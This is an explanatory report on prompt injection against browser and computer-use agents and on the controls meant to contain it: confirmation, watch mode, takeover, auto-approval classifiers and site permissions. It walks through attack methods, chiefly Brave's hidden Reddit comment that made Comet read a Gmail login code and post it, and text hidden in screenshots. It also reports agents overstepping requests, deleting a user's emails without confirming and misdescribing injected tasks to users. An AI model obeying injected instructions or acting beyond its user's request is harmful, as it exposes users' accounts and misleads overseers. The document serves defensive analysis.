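# User confirmation, watch mode and takeover as defences against prompt injection in browser and computer-use agents

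## Prompt injection in browser agents and Brave's findings on Perplexity Comet

A browser agent is an AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates on a user's behalf. A computer-use agent does the same across a whole computer, using screenshots, mouse and keyboard. People use these agents to book flights, fill in forms or sort email, and much of that work requires access to accounts the user has already logged into. The agents' main security problem is prompt injection, in which an agent follows text placed in content it reads, such as a page, email or image, as if the user had written it.

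Vendors have no reliable way to stop a model from following such text, so they also keep the user involved. The agent asks before it buys or sends something (confirmation), pauses on sensitive sites when the user stops watching (OpenAI's watch mode), and hands the browser to the user for passwords and payments (takeover). Some products also restrict the agent to permitted sites or to a separate machine. How much these controls help depends on what an injected instruction can make an agent do. One well-documented early case is the set of flaws that Brave, a browser maker, found in 2025 in Comet, the search company Perplexity's AI browser.

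### How a browser agent works

A browser agent runs in a loop. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the announcement of the model behind the company's agent Operator, sets it out roughly like this:

1. The user types a request, for example to find a concert hall in London that seats 150 people.
2. The software captures the current page and adds it to the model's context, the running record of text and images from which the model produces its output. Operator captures a screenshot; other agents take the page's text.
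3. The model works out a next step from the request, the captures so far and its own earlier actions.
4. It outputs an action, such as a click or some text to type, and the browser carries it out.
5. The page changes or a new one loads, the software captures that, and the loop repeats until the model judges the task complete or needs something from the user.

Prompt injection becomes possible when a browser agent adds a web page to the context that holds the user's request. The context then also contains text written by the page's owner or by anyone able to post a comment there.

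In the December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is so hard to fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web form and the database runs them. Programmers solved that with parameterised queries, which pass the input to the database in a form that it can never execute. Language models have no equivalent, because they predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens so far, and only a tendency learned in training leads them to treat some text as instructions and other text as material to work on.

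Developers can strengthen that tendency by training the model to give the user's words priority, marking page text as data, or running detectors for suspicious content. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but they don't supply the missing boundary. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges, and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. The practical advice is to assume some injections will succeed and to use ordinary, non-AI code to limit what the system can then do.

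### The attack on Comet

In mid-2025, Brave's engineers were building a browser agent into its assistant, Leo, and looked at rival products for comparison, including Comet, which Perplexity had launched on 9 July. *Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib, 20 August 2025) reported that when a user asked Comet to summarise a page, the browser passed part of the page straight to the model without distinguishing it from the user's request.

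In Brave's demonstration, an attacker has posted a Reddit comment with instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it. When the user opens the thread and presses Comet's summary button, the model receives the comment along with the rest of the page, and the agent follows the hidden instructions. It reads the user's email address from their Perplexity account page and starts a new login with that address, so that Perplexity emails a one-time code. It then opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and reads the code. Finally, it posts the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment, so the attacker can use them to take over the Perplexity account.

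After the user pressed one button to request a summary, Comet opened Gmail and wrote on Reddit without any further input, although the summary required neither. Many other services also send login codes by email, so the same attack would presumably work against accounts on those services.

Perplexity had some warning of this kind of attack. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an audit that Perplexity commissioned before launching the browser. In April 2025, the security firm's testers extracted Gmail content through page summaries. Perplexity's security lead credited the audit with closing those gaps before launch. Brave reported its own attack sixteen days after launch, which suggests that the fixes addressed particular techniques more than the underlying weakness.

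### The disclosure and Perplexity's reply

Secondary reports disagree about the dates. Digital Watch's *Brave uncovers vulnerability in Perplexity's Comet that risked sensitive user data* has Brave disclosing the flaw to Perplexity on 11 August, while the timeline in PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* puts the report on 20 August. Brave's own post gives this sequence, all in 2025:

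- **25 July:** Brave discovers the flaw and reports it to Perplexity.
- **27 July:** Perplexity acknowledges the report and makes a first fix.
- **28 July:** Brave retests, finds the fix incomplete and sends more details.
- **11 August:** Brave gives Perplexity one week's notice of publication.
- **13 August:** A final test suggests that Perplexity has closed the hole.
- **20 August:** Brave publishes. A later update to the post adds that Perplexity still had not fully mitigated this kind of attack, and that Brave had reported it again.

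Perplexity's head of communications said "This vulnerability is fixed" and pointed to the company's bug bounty programme and its work with Brave. The statement seems to contradict Brave's update, unless it referred only to the demonstrated attack.

On 27 and 28 August, another security firm, LayerX, told Perplexity that a single crafted link could make Comet send out a user's email and calendar data. According to PPC Land, Perplexity replied that it saw "no security impact" and marked the reports as not applicable. By 22 October, however, Perplexity's security team had written that prompt injection "remains an unsolved problem across the industry".

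Brave competes with Perplexity for users, and its post about the Comet vulnerability also promotes Leo's upcoming agent. This commercial interest justifies discounting some of the post's framing but gives little reason to doubt the finding. Perplexity responded to the report with a fix within two days, and Trail of Bits had obtained a similar result while working for Perplexity.

### Why the same-origin policy does not help

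Browsers already have a defence against one site reading another's data, the same-origin policy. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, give the standard definition. The origin of a page *w* is a combination of three parts of its address:

*o(w) = (scheme, host name, port number)*

Under the same-origin policy, a browser lets a script on one page read another page's data only if both pages have the same scheme (http or https), host and port. The http and https versions of a page therefore have different origins. The policy stops a malicious page in one tab from reading the bank account open in another. A user who copies text from one tab and pastes it into another does not violate the policy, because a person has chosen to move the data.

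In Brave's attack, the agent opened Gmail in the user's own browser, where the user was logged in, and Gmail served the inbox as it would to its owner. The agent then typed the code from the inbox into a Reddit comment. Each step was legitimate on its own site, and no script on Reddit ever requested anything from Gmail. The code passed from one site to the other through the model's context, where the browser does not compare origins. Google, which builds an agent into Chrome, similarly says of its own design that an attacker who compromises an agent able to interact with any site has effectively bypassed Site Isolation, one of the boundaries Chrome uses to keep sites apart.

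### Text hidden in screenshots

Brave's second post, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, 21 October 2025), describes an attack on a Comet feature that lets users ask questions about a screenshot of a page. Chaikin and Sahib wrote instructions into an image in faint light blue on a yellow background, which a person can hardly see. Comet extracted the text and passed it to the model with the user's question. Filters that clean up a page's text don't stop this attack, because the instructions arrive in an image. Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October and gave notice the next day that it would publish.

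The same post covers Fellou, a smaller AI browser. Telling its agent to go to a page was enough to send the page's content to the model, without the user asking for a summary, and plainly visible instructions on the page worked as an attack. Brave had reported that flaw on 20 August. It withheld a third case, in the browser Opera Neon, at the vendor's request and published it later. The software developer Simon Willison notes in his commentary on the post, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, that Brave did not make clear whether Perplexity or Fellou had mitigated the flaws.

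The screenshot attack matters for any control that relies on a watching user, because even a fully attentive user will not see the instruction on the page. At best, they can notice that the agent has started behaving oddly.

### What Brave recommended

Brave proposed four defences in its August post. The browser should keep the user's request separate from page content and always treat that content as untrusted. It should check, independently of the model, that each action the model proposes matches the user's request. It should require the user's involvement in sensitive actions, for instance by asking for confirmation immediately before sending an email. It should also isolate agent browsing from ordinary browsing, so that users don't enter the riskier mode by accident. In October Brave added that an agent should open websites or read email only when the user explicitly invokes it.

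Separating the user's request from the page would have stopped the Reddit attack only if the model respected the separation, which David C warns against relying on. An action check might well have caught the visit to Gmail, but the checker is usually another model. Requiring confirmation before the Reddit reply would have stopped the agent from posting the code, provided the user read the confirmation request. Isolation depends on neither the model's judgement nor the user's attention, because an agent without a Gmail session has no code to read, but that agent also cannot help with the user's email.

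Brave opened its own agent for early testing in December 2025 with most of this in place. The user has to start the agent deliberately, and a second model compares its planned actions with the user's request. Brave tells users that the agent also runs in a separate profile with its own cookies and logins. At the release, Brave wrote that guardrails "are not proof of safety", because page content can subvert the first model's output to attack the second. Sahib writes on a personal page, *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, that OpenAI built several of Brave's recommendations into its Atlas browser.

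### The University of Washington study

Brave's posts describe individual flaws in rival products. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, an academic paper by Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), makes a broader comparison of seven products. They assumed that some prompt injections will succeed and examined what the browser around the model does to contain them. They tested the latest stable version of each product in late January and early February 2026.

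The researchers put up pages on two domains. On one they wrote that a fictional Alice likes cats, and on the other that she likes horses. They then displayed the horses page in a frame on the cats page, as sites do with advertisements, and asked the agent which animals Alice likes. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the embedded page. They also asked each agent to type into a text field and, in a further test, to take any actions that the page specified. When an agent did not comply, they tried at least three times in fresh chats.

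| Browser | Reads a frame from another site | Types into a page at the user's request | Typed what the page specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, without Agent Mode | No | With permission | With permission |
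| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

To steal content from another site, an attacker needs an agent that can both read that content and type it somewhere, and four of the seven products can do both. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the attack on Atlas. Instructions on a page led the agent to summarise the page together with its embedded frame and enter the summary into a form that submitted itself to the attacker's server. The attack also worked in reverse, with the embedded frame taking content from the page around it. The reverse case is more worrying because most sites that hold secrets don't let unknown sites embed them, while many sites carry third-party advertisements.

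For Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, the study shows only that the preconditions exist. Those agents refused the page's instructions, though the attempt was deliberately crude and a better one might succeed. The researchers ran Claude for Chrome with the setting that lets it act without asking, so its result is weak evidence of how it behaves with confirmations on. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could both read a password that the screen showed only as dots.

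Brave, Google and Microsoft sent substantive replies. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. That objection has some merit, since the injection in the Atlas demonstration was simplified. The paper lists Perplexity among the companies that had not replied, but according to the University of Washington's later news release, Perplexity declined the report. Gifts from Microsoft, whose Edge was among the products tested, partly funded the work.

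In June 2026, Wang and colleagues partly answered OpenAI's objection. In their tests, the agent first handled private data on one site and then visited another that carried an injection. They tested 50 pairings of site types, using imitation pages, and ran Atlas three times on each. The private data ended up on the attacker's page in 99 of the 150 Atlas runs. Comet also leaked data at least once in the large majority of pairings with each of the three models they tried in it. Three runs per pairing are too few to rank site types, but the totals leave little doubt that the exposure is real.

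They also found leaks without an attacker. When one page displayed another in a frame and the user asked for a summary in a text box, the open-source browser BrowserOS copied the framed site's data to the outer page every time. Visiting the two sites one after the other, with no injection, produced no such leak.

### The products and their dates

- **23 January 2025:** OpenAI releases Operator, a browser agent, as a research preview.
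- **July 2025:** OpenAI launches ChatGPT agent, which brings Operator's browsing into ChatGPT.
- **26 August 2025:** Anthropic launches Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, as a research preview for 1,000 subscribers.
- **21 October 2025:** OpenAI launches the ChatGPT Atlas browser. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* sets its closure for 9 August 2026.
- **9 July 2026:** OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent for long office tasks. The new desktop app that comes with it has a built-in browser and can operate the user's computer, PPC Land reports.

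## Confirmation and watch mode: when the user must approve or supervise

When an agent asks for confirmation, it states what it is about to do and waits for the user's approval. If it paused before every click, the job would take longer than if the user did it by hand, so the vendor has to choose which actions are worth interrupting the user for.

### Which actions need confirmation

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the agent, explains how the company chose which actions need a safeguard. OpenAI rated the tasks users might set, and the individual actions within them, by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. In the card's example, the agent buys a pair of shoes by searching for them, going to the retailer's checkout page and completing the purchase. A bad search does no harm, but buying the wrong pair annoys the user and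 means a return, so OpenAI requires a safeguard at the purchase, as it does for sending an email or deleting a calendar event.

OpenAI considered some tasks too risky even with the user's approval, and trained Operator to refuse them. These "proactive refusals" covered banking transactions, stock trades and other high-stakes decisions. Refusal is also only a trained tendency, so it sometimes fails. Operator refused 94% of such tasks on a synthetic test set. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the later ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, a lower rate than either version of Operator.

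### How often the agents ask

To find out how much confirmations were needed, OpenAI ran Operator's model without any mitigations on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors. Users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were irreversible or possibly severe:

- an email to the wrong recipient
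- a medication reminder with the wrong date
- a wrong item in a food order
- two cases of wrongly removing email labels in bulk

OpenAI reports that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. It doesn't show the calculation, and the figure can only be rough because it is based on just 13 errors.

The better-documented measure is confirmation recall, the share of cases needing confirmation in which the agent asks for it. Operator's recall was 92% on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. For o3 Operator, a May 2025 version built on a newer model, OpenAI (2025) reported 94% on the same evaluation and 100% on financial transactions. ChatGPT agent scored 91.0%, though OpenAI considers that an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many confirmations as missing. The ChatGPT agent system card lists slightly lower scores for the two Operator versions than originally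 reported, 90.8% and 92.1%, so the three agents were about level. ChatGPT agent's recall was higher on the actions OpenAI calls critical, at 100% for financial transactions and permission changes and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

Recall says nothing about unnecessary requests. An agent that asked before every action would score 100%, and its users would probably soon stop reading.

OpenAI presents these figures as tests of the model's own mistakes. The ChatGPT agent results appear under the heading "Agent makes a mistake", and nobody was trying to mislead the agent. OpenAI also counts confirmations as a defence against prompt injection, calling them "speed bumps" for attackers in the Operator card. But none of the three cards reports how often an agent still asks for confirmation after an injection has misled it.

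### What confirmation must assume to stop an injection

The argument that confirmation protects against injected instructions has five premises:

1. The harmful step counts as a consequential action.
2. The misled agent still asks.
3. The request describes the action truthfully.
4. The approval is the user's own.
5. The user reads the request and recognises the problem.

In the attack on Comet, posting the login code to Reddit would have counted as consequential under a policy like OpenAI's, but opening Gmail and reading the code probably would not, because reading changes nothing. Some injections need no consequential action. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of an apartment listing with hidden text that makes the agent recommend it, so the user gets bad advice without having anything to approve. Harm can also come from a series of steps that each look acceptable.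 *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this problem by testing approval screens that show the cumulative consequences.

The weakest premise seems to be that a misled agent will still ask for confirmation. OpenAI trained its models to request it, but the model deciding whether to ask has just read the attacker's text. If that text can persuade the model to send an email, it may also persuade it that the user has already agreed. Agents can fail to ask even without an attacker. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, only for it to start deleting messages from her real inbox. Ordinary code could enforce the pause without relying on the model, but it can't easily identify which click on an unfamiliar site makes the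 purchase.

When the agent does ask for confirmation, its description of the task may come from the attacker. In one of the Operator card's examples, the user asks Operator to check Gmail, where an email instructs the agent to take a survey. Operator asks the user first, which OpenAI counts as a success, but its question describes the survey as one "that you requested me to complete", when the user had requested only an email check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to show human reviewers harmless-looking summaries. A confirmation request can also be accurate but uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, found 31 in which the approval prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files.

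Users may also have approved the action in advance, without knowing what it would be. For connected apps, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists "Allow low-risk actions" and "Always allow" among the possible answers to an approval request. Such a standing permission covers injected actions as well as genuine ones. In 80 of the 290 incident reports, users had turned on a mode that approved everything. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that the agent could sometimes proceed when the user gave no feedback.

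Confirmation also depends on the user's judgement. Yan asked 113 US residents from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to approve every action individually allowed those seven 40.3% of the time. Nearly all of them let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which was harmless, and without that item the figure drops to about 32%. But 12 of the 34 approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet, and 12 let the agent read private messages. The requests came from the agent's own overreach, so the study doesn't show how people respond to an attacker's wording. Participants also had nothing real to lose.

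A simple calculation shows how the premises combine. Suppose the harmful action always counts as consequential, the request is truthful, and nobody has approved it in advance. Suppose also that a misled agent asks as often as Operator did in OpenAI's test, and that the user spots the problem half the time. The second number is an assumption for illustration. Then:

*share of harmful actions stopped = recall × share the user spots = 0.92 × 0.50 = 0.46*

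Confirmation stops 46% of harmful actions. Raising recall to 100% would increase that share only to 50%, so at this level of recall most of the remaining improvement has to come from the user. If injections also reduce recall, which seems likely, the share stopped would fall below 46%.

### OpenAI's current rules

OpenAI has since written rules that address some of these gaps. According to its *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the agent asks before sharing personal information, making purchases, deleting data, changing account permissions or sending messages. Before it shares sensitive information, it explains what it will send, where and why. It asks immediately before sending, even if the user has already approved the website or the task. Instructions from a website cannot authorise any of these actions.

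Treating information sharing as a separate action would cover more of what attackers want than a rule about purchases and emails. Naming the destination also lets the user check where the information is going. The July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* similarly told users to check the recipient, the price and the proposed action before they confirmed. These statements describe what the product should do, without test results. The rule about website instructions depends on the model obeying it, unless separate software enforces it. OpenAI does, however, add a review before each call to a site tool, which is a function that a website offers directly to the agent.

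### Watch mode

OpenAI introduced watch mode with Operator, for sites where a mistake could do more damage. Email was the main example, because the agent might share something sensitive by accident. Operator paused automatically when the user became inactive or navigated away from the page. The user saw a warning with the site's name, for instance mail.google.com, a notice that the site handled sensitive data, and a suggestion to enlarge the view of the agent's browser. The warning had two buttons, "Keep paused" and "Monitor task".

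ChatGPT agent turned on watch mode when it used the visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account. Watch mode then stayed on "for the rest of the trajectory", meaning all the agent's remaining steps in that task, even after it left the sensitive site. This matters for prompt injection because in the Comet attack the code leaked only after the agent had left Gmail. The Atlas browser also had a version of watch mode, which OpenAI said paused the agent if the user moved away from the sensitive tab.

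All of these versions checked for presence, which is easier to measure than attention. Software can detect that a tab is in front or that the mouse has moved recently, but not whether the user is following what the agent does. OpenAI compared watching the agent to keeping your hands on the wheel of a self-driving car, which has the same weakness, since a driver can hold the wheel while thinking about something else. Watch mode also lets the agent carry on unless the user steps in, whereas a confirmation holds the action until the user approves it. Submitting a form may take only a moment, which leaves the user little time to intervene.

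Watch mode seems to have disappeared along with the products that had it. Atlas has closed, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page now says the agent is no longer available, above old text that still describes watch mode. Its replacement for delegated web tasks is a cloud browser. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says, as of late November 2026, that the agent keeps working after the user leaves the conversation, closes the computer or turns off the phone, and stops only when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. The browser couldn't sign in to websites when it launched in July, but now it can, so an agent can work inside a logged-in account with nobody watching. OpenAI's 2025 design was meant to prevent this for email and banking.

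The desktop app's built-in browser lets the user and ChatGPT see the same page, but OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* does not mention a pause when the user looks elsewhere. An undocumented form of watch mode may still exist there.

### Do supervising users notice an attack?

The evidence on whether users notice a compromised agent is discouraging. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with agents the researchers had compromised. Five of the nine scenarios used instructions hidden in content the agent read. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted "unsure" as a yes.

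Only 8.6% of participants noticed when the sole warning was a notice at the start. With a reminder beside every response, 20% noticed, and with an alert that interrupted work when the output looked suspicious, 25% did. The paper reports group sizes inconsistently, as about 100 people each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another, so the differences between warnings deserve less weight than the low rates overall. Participants with technical expertise did slightly worse than the others. Li and colleagues suggest that the experts judged the quality of the agent's work but trusted how it worked without checking.

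Most of these people missed the attack even though they were actively using the agent. However, many of the attacks left few visible signs. A manipulated ranking of job candidates looks much like a legitimate one, while an agent that suddenly opens Gmail when summarizing Reddit content should be easier to catch.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports a more favourable result for a related problem, web pages designed to manipulate people into choices such as accepting hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on screen, found the work more demanding, and became less aware of the manipulative designs. *VPI-Bench* (2025), a test of injection attacks on computer-use agents, assumes no supervision but notes that real users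 might see the malicious message and intervene. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this would protect only a minority of users.

### Approval fatigue

People also get worse at reviewing requests as they receive more of them. Perplexity and Anthropic both identify this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, according to the *Singapore Consensus*. The best published numbers come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), up from 93% in an earlier account.

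A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are presumably safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do read some of what they're shown. To test this more directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands. They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the user in the calculation above spots 13.6% of problems, the share of harmful actions stopped falls from 46% to about 13%.

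The testers had no project of their own at risk in the test environment, which may have made them more careless than usual. Terminal commands are also harder to read than "send this email to this address". Yan's participants, who saw plain-language descriptions and only 18 requests, blocked about 60% of the overreach. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of repetition, but the drop within Anthropic's sessions suggests the effect is real.

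Asking users less often is not enough by itself. A second group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw fewer requests than people who approved actions one by one, but still approved 66.8% of the out-of-scope actions that reached them. The timing of requests may matter more. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirmations during a long task reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them to a single check at the end.

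### Automatic approval in Claude in Chrome

Anthropic's answer is automatic approval, in which a safety check, not the user, reviews each action before it runs. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for its browser extension, which launched as Claude for Chrome:

- Manual: Claude asks before each action. In the older version of the side panel, it instead presents a plan with the websites it will use, and after approval works within that plan.
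- Auto: Claude keeps working while the safety check reviews each action. If the check blocks something, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After repeated blocks it returns to asking at every step.
- Skip: Claude does not pause to ask, and nothing checks its actions automatically. This is the setting formerly called "Act without asking", which the University of Washington researchers used.

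Anthropic prohibits some actions in every mode, including purchases. The guide also lists actions that always need explicit permission, such as entering sensitive information into a website. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the guide's description of Skip.

Auto is the default when the side panel runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that Auto would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

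Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the check used in the programming agent. A classifier, itself a language model, receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content it has read. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action and keeps injected text out of the classifier's input. The classifier first makes a fast yes-or-no decision, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. Unlike a trained habit of asking the user, the check doesn't rely on a misled agent to recognise that an action needs approval.

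The main evidence for the change is a comparison between the classifier and people. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers saw, and its performance did not decline over a session. The testers caught only six commands that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the share caught by about half a percentage point. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of Auto sessions involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence because people may choose different modes for different work.

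These figures all come from Claude Code, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run uninterrupted. Programmers can often undo an agent's mistake by restoring an earlier version of a file, but users cannot take back an email that an agent has sent. In an earlier test on 52 real actions where Claude had overstepped, the classifier missed 17%. In most of these misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Users know better than any classifier what they have consented to, and Anthropic concedes that Auto is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

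Anthropic therefore suggests that users consider switching back to Manual for work involving money, messages sent in their name or important files. This is reasonable advice for limiting harm from the agent's own mistakes, since the stakes depend on the task. It helps less against prompt injection, because an attacker can change what the task involves after the user has chosen the mode.

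## Takeover, site permissions and dedicated machines: limiting what the agent can reach

Takeover, site permissions and dedicated machines limit what an agent can see and reach, while confirmation and watch mode govern what it may do. Limits on reach can hold even after a prompt injection has fully misled the model. An agent can't leak a password it has never seen, or read an inbox it has no login for. But most useful tasks need some access, and an attacker can use injected instructions to misuse whatever access the agent has.

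### Takeover during a login

In takeover, the user operates the agent's browser directly, typically to enter a password or payment details. OpenAI describes a login in ChatGPT agent roughly like this:

1. The agent reaches a login page, pauses and prompts the user to take control of its browser.
2. The user chooses "Take over browser" from a menu and types the password into the website's own form.
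3. The software captures no screenshots while the user is in control, so the password doesn't enter the model's context.
4. The user hands back control, and the agent tries to continue from where it stopped, now logged in.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) adds that ChatGPT neither collects nor stores what the user types during takeover. If so, no instruction the agent reads later can make it reveal a password typed then. But once the user hands back control, the agent might be able to read a password left in an unsubmitted form, so it's safer to submit the form first. The University of Washington researchers found that two agents could read passwords that the screen showed only as dots.

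Takeover doesn't limit what the agent does once it is logged in. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner, using their calendar and recent emails. While researching restaurants, the agent reads a malicious comment telling it to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to another website. The user's Gmail password stays secret, but the attacker still gets the code. The attack on Comet worked the same way.

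Keeping the password secret still has some value. An attacker who steals it can log in from their own computer at any time and try it on other sites, while one who can only mislead the agent has to work through the agent while it is logged in. The difference is small for email, though, because a leaked reset code can give the attacker lasting access to another account.

### Logins that outlast the task

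When a user logs in, the website stores a small piece of data, called a cookie, in the browser to identify them on later visits. ChatGPT agent kept these cookies for as long as each site's policy allowed, so a login made for one task could still be active days later, when the agent read a malicious page during a different task. Users could delete all browsing data and log out of every site with one click in the settings. OpenAI advised them to clear the data after sensitive sessions, but this works only if they remember to do it.

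The Atlas browser offered a more reliable option, logged-out mode. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* states that an agent in this mode used none of the browser's existing cookies and was not logged in to any account without the user's specific approval. In an attack like the one on Comet, Gmail would have shown the agent a login page instead of the inbox. But logged-out mode only suited tasks that need no account, such as comparing prices. Now that Atlas has been shut down, the closest equivalent is probably the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app, which OpenAI keeps separate from the user's Chrome profile and logins.

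### How sign-in returned to ChatGPT

When OpenAI replaced ChatGPT agent with ChatGPT Work in mid-2026, users lost takeover for a while. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, one user reported that Work could open LinkedIn but couldn't get past the login, because it had no way to hand the browser over to the user. Another wrote that Work refused to operate a test site even after they had logged in manually. When they asked why, the model's reply was that its browser controls did not allow it to read logged-in pages.

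These are unverified forum reports, and a model's account of its own restrictions is weak evidence. But the users were right on the main point, because OpenAI had launched the cloud browser without sign-in or payments, so a task stopped when a site required either. This was inconvenient, but it meant that an injection had no logged-in account to misuse.

OpenAI added sign-in on 25 August 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. The agent now pauses at a supported login page and presents a secure form. The username and password go straight to the remote browser, and OpenAI says the model can't see them and ChatGPT doesn't store them. Full takeover is also available again. If the agent gets stuck, it asks the user to take over from a phone or computer, and users can request a takeover link themselves.

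Before the form appears, a separate model checks the request and the destination for signs of phishing. This addresses a weakness of takeover, since a misled agent could bring the user to a fake login page and ask them to sign in. Users can also check the address and inspect the live page, but they may not bother if they trust the agent to find the right site.

The login then persists for future tasks until it expires. Notebookcheck argues that this lasting session is the real risk, because its cookie opens the account without a password or second factor, and it sits on a remote computer the user can't see. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer signed in to two sites from an iPhone and could then use both from a Mac. Signing in never worked in Safari on the Mac, where the takeover screen sometimes froze, and one site needed a manual takeover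 on the phone to solve a CAPTCHA. Users can sign the agent out by clearing one site's cookies or all of them.

### Filling in passwords with 1Password

Claude in Chrome works with the user's existing logins, so many tasks never reach a login page. For those that do, the password manager 1Password launched an integration on 16 July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *1Password brings secure credential access to Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). When Claude requests a login, 1Password's desktop app shows the user which stored item it would release. The user approves, swaps or denies it and confirms with a fingerprint or other biometric check. 1Password's own extension then fills in the form, so the user doesn't type anything.

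According to 1Password, Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the password, submits the form and checks that the submission worked. If it failed, 1Password clears the form before Claude looks again, so Claude can't see a password left in an unsubmitted form, as an agent could after takeover. 1Password also says it fills in a login only on pages that match the websites saved with it. It therefore won't fill one in on a fake page at a different address, even if both the model and the user believe the page is real. That seems a stronger defence against phishing than a model's judgement of whether a page looks suspicious.

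Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes the integration as a beta for the Claude desktop app on macOS, covering logins and one-time codes but not credit cards. It covers only the one-time codes that 1Password generates, so an agent with access to the user's email account can still read codes that arrive by email. 1Password lists the agent's behaviour after sign-in among its "accepted risks" and leaves that risk to the agent's own safeguards.

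### Site permissions in Claude in Chrome

A site permission lets the agent act on a named website. Anthropic called permissions "the first line of defense against prompt injection" in Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the August 2025 launch post. When Claude needs permission for a site, Anthropic gives the user three choices:

- **"Allow this action"** covers a single action, and Claude asks again before the next one.
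- **"Always allow actions on this site"** lets Claude keep acting there until the user revokes the permission in the extension's settings.
- **"Decline"** blocks the action.

Some actions have stricter rules, which applied as follows in mid-November 2026:

| Rule | Actions |
|---|---|
| Claude asks even on a site the user always allows | Downloading a file; entering potentially sensitive information; granting authorisations |
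| Claude needs explicit permission in every mode | Changing permission settings; granting authorisations; entering potentially sensitive information; permanently deleting emails, files or messages |
| Prohibited | Purchases and financial transactions; creating accounts; handling sensitive card or ID data; downloading files from untrusted sources; financial advice; trades; changing system files; carrying out instructions from emails or web content |

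The last prohibition effectively bans Claude from obeying injected instructions. Software can block an address, but only a model can judge whether an action comes from the user's request or from text on a page, and prompt injection works by corrupting that judgement. Anthropic's late-August guide still prohibited permanent deletion, but by mid-November Claude could do it with permission.

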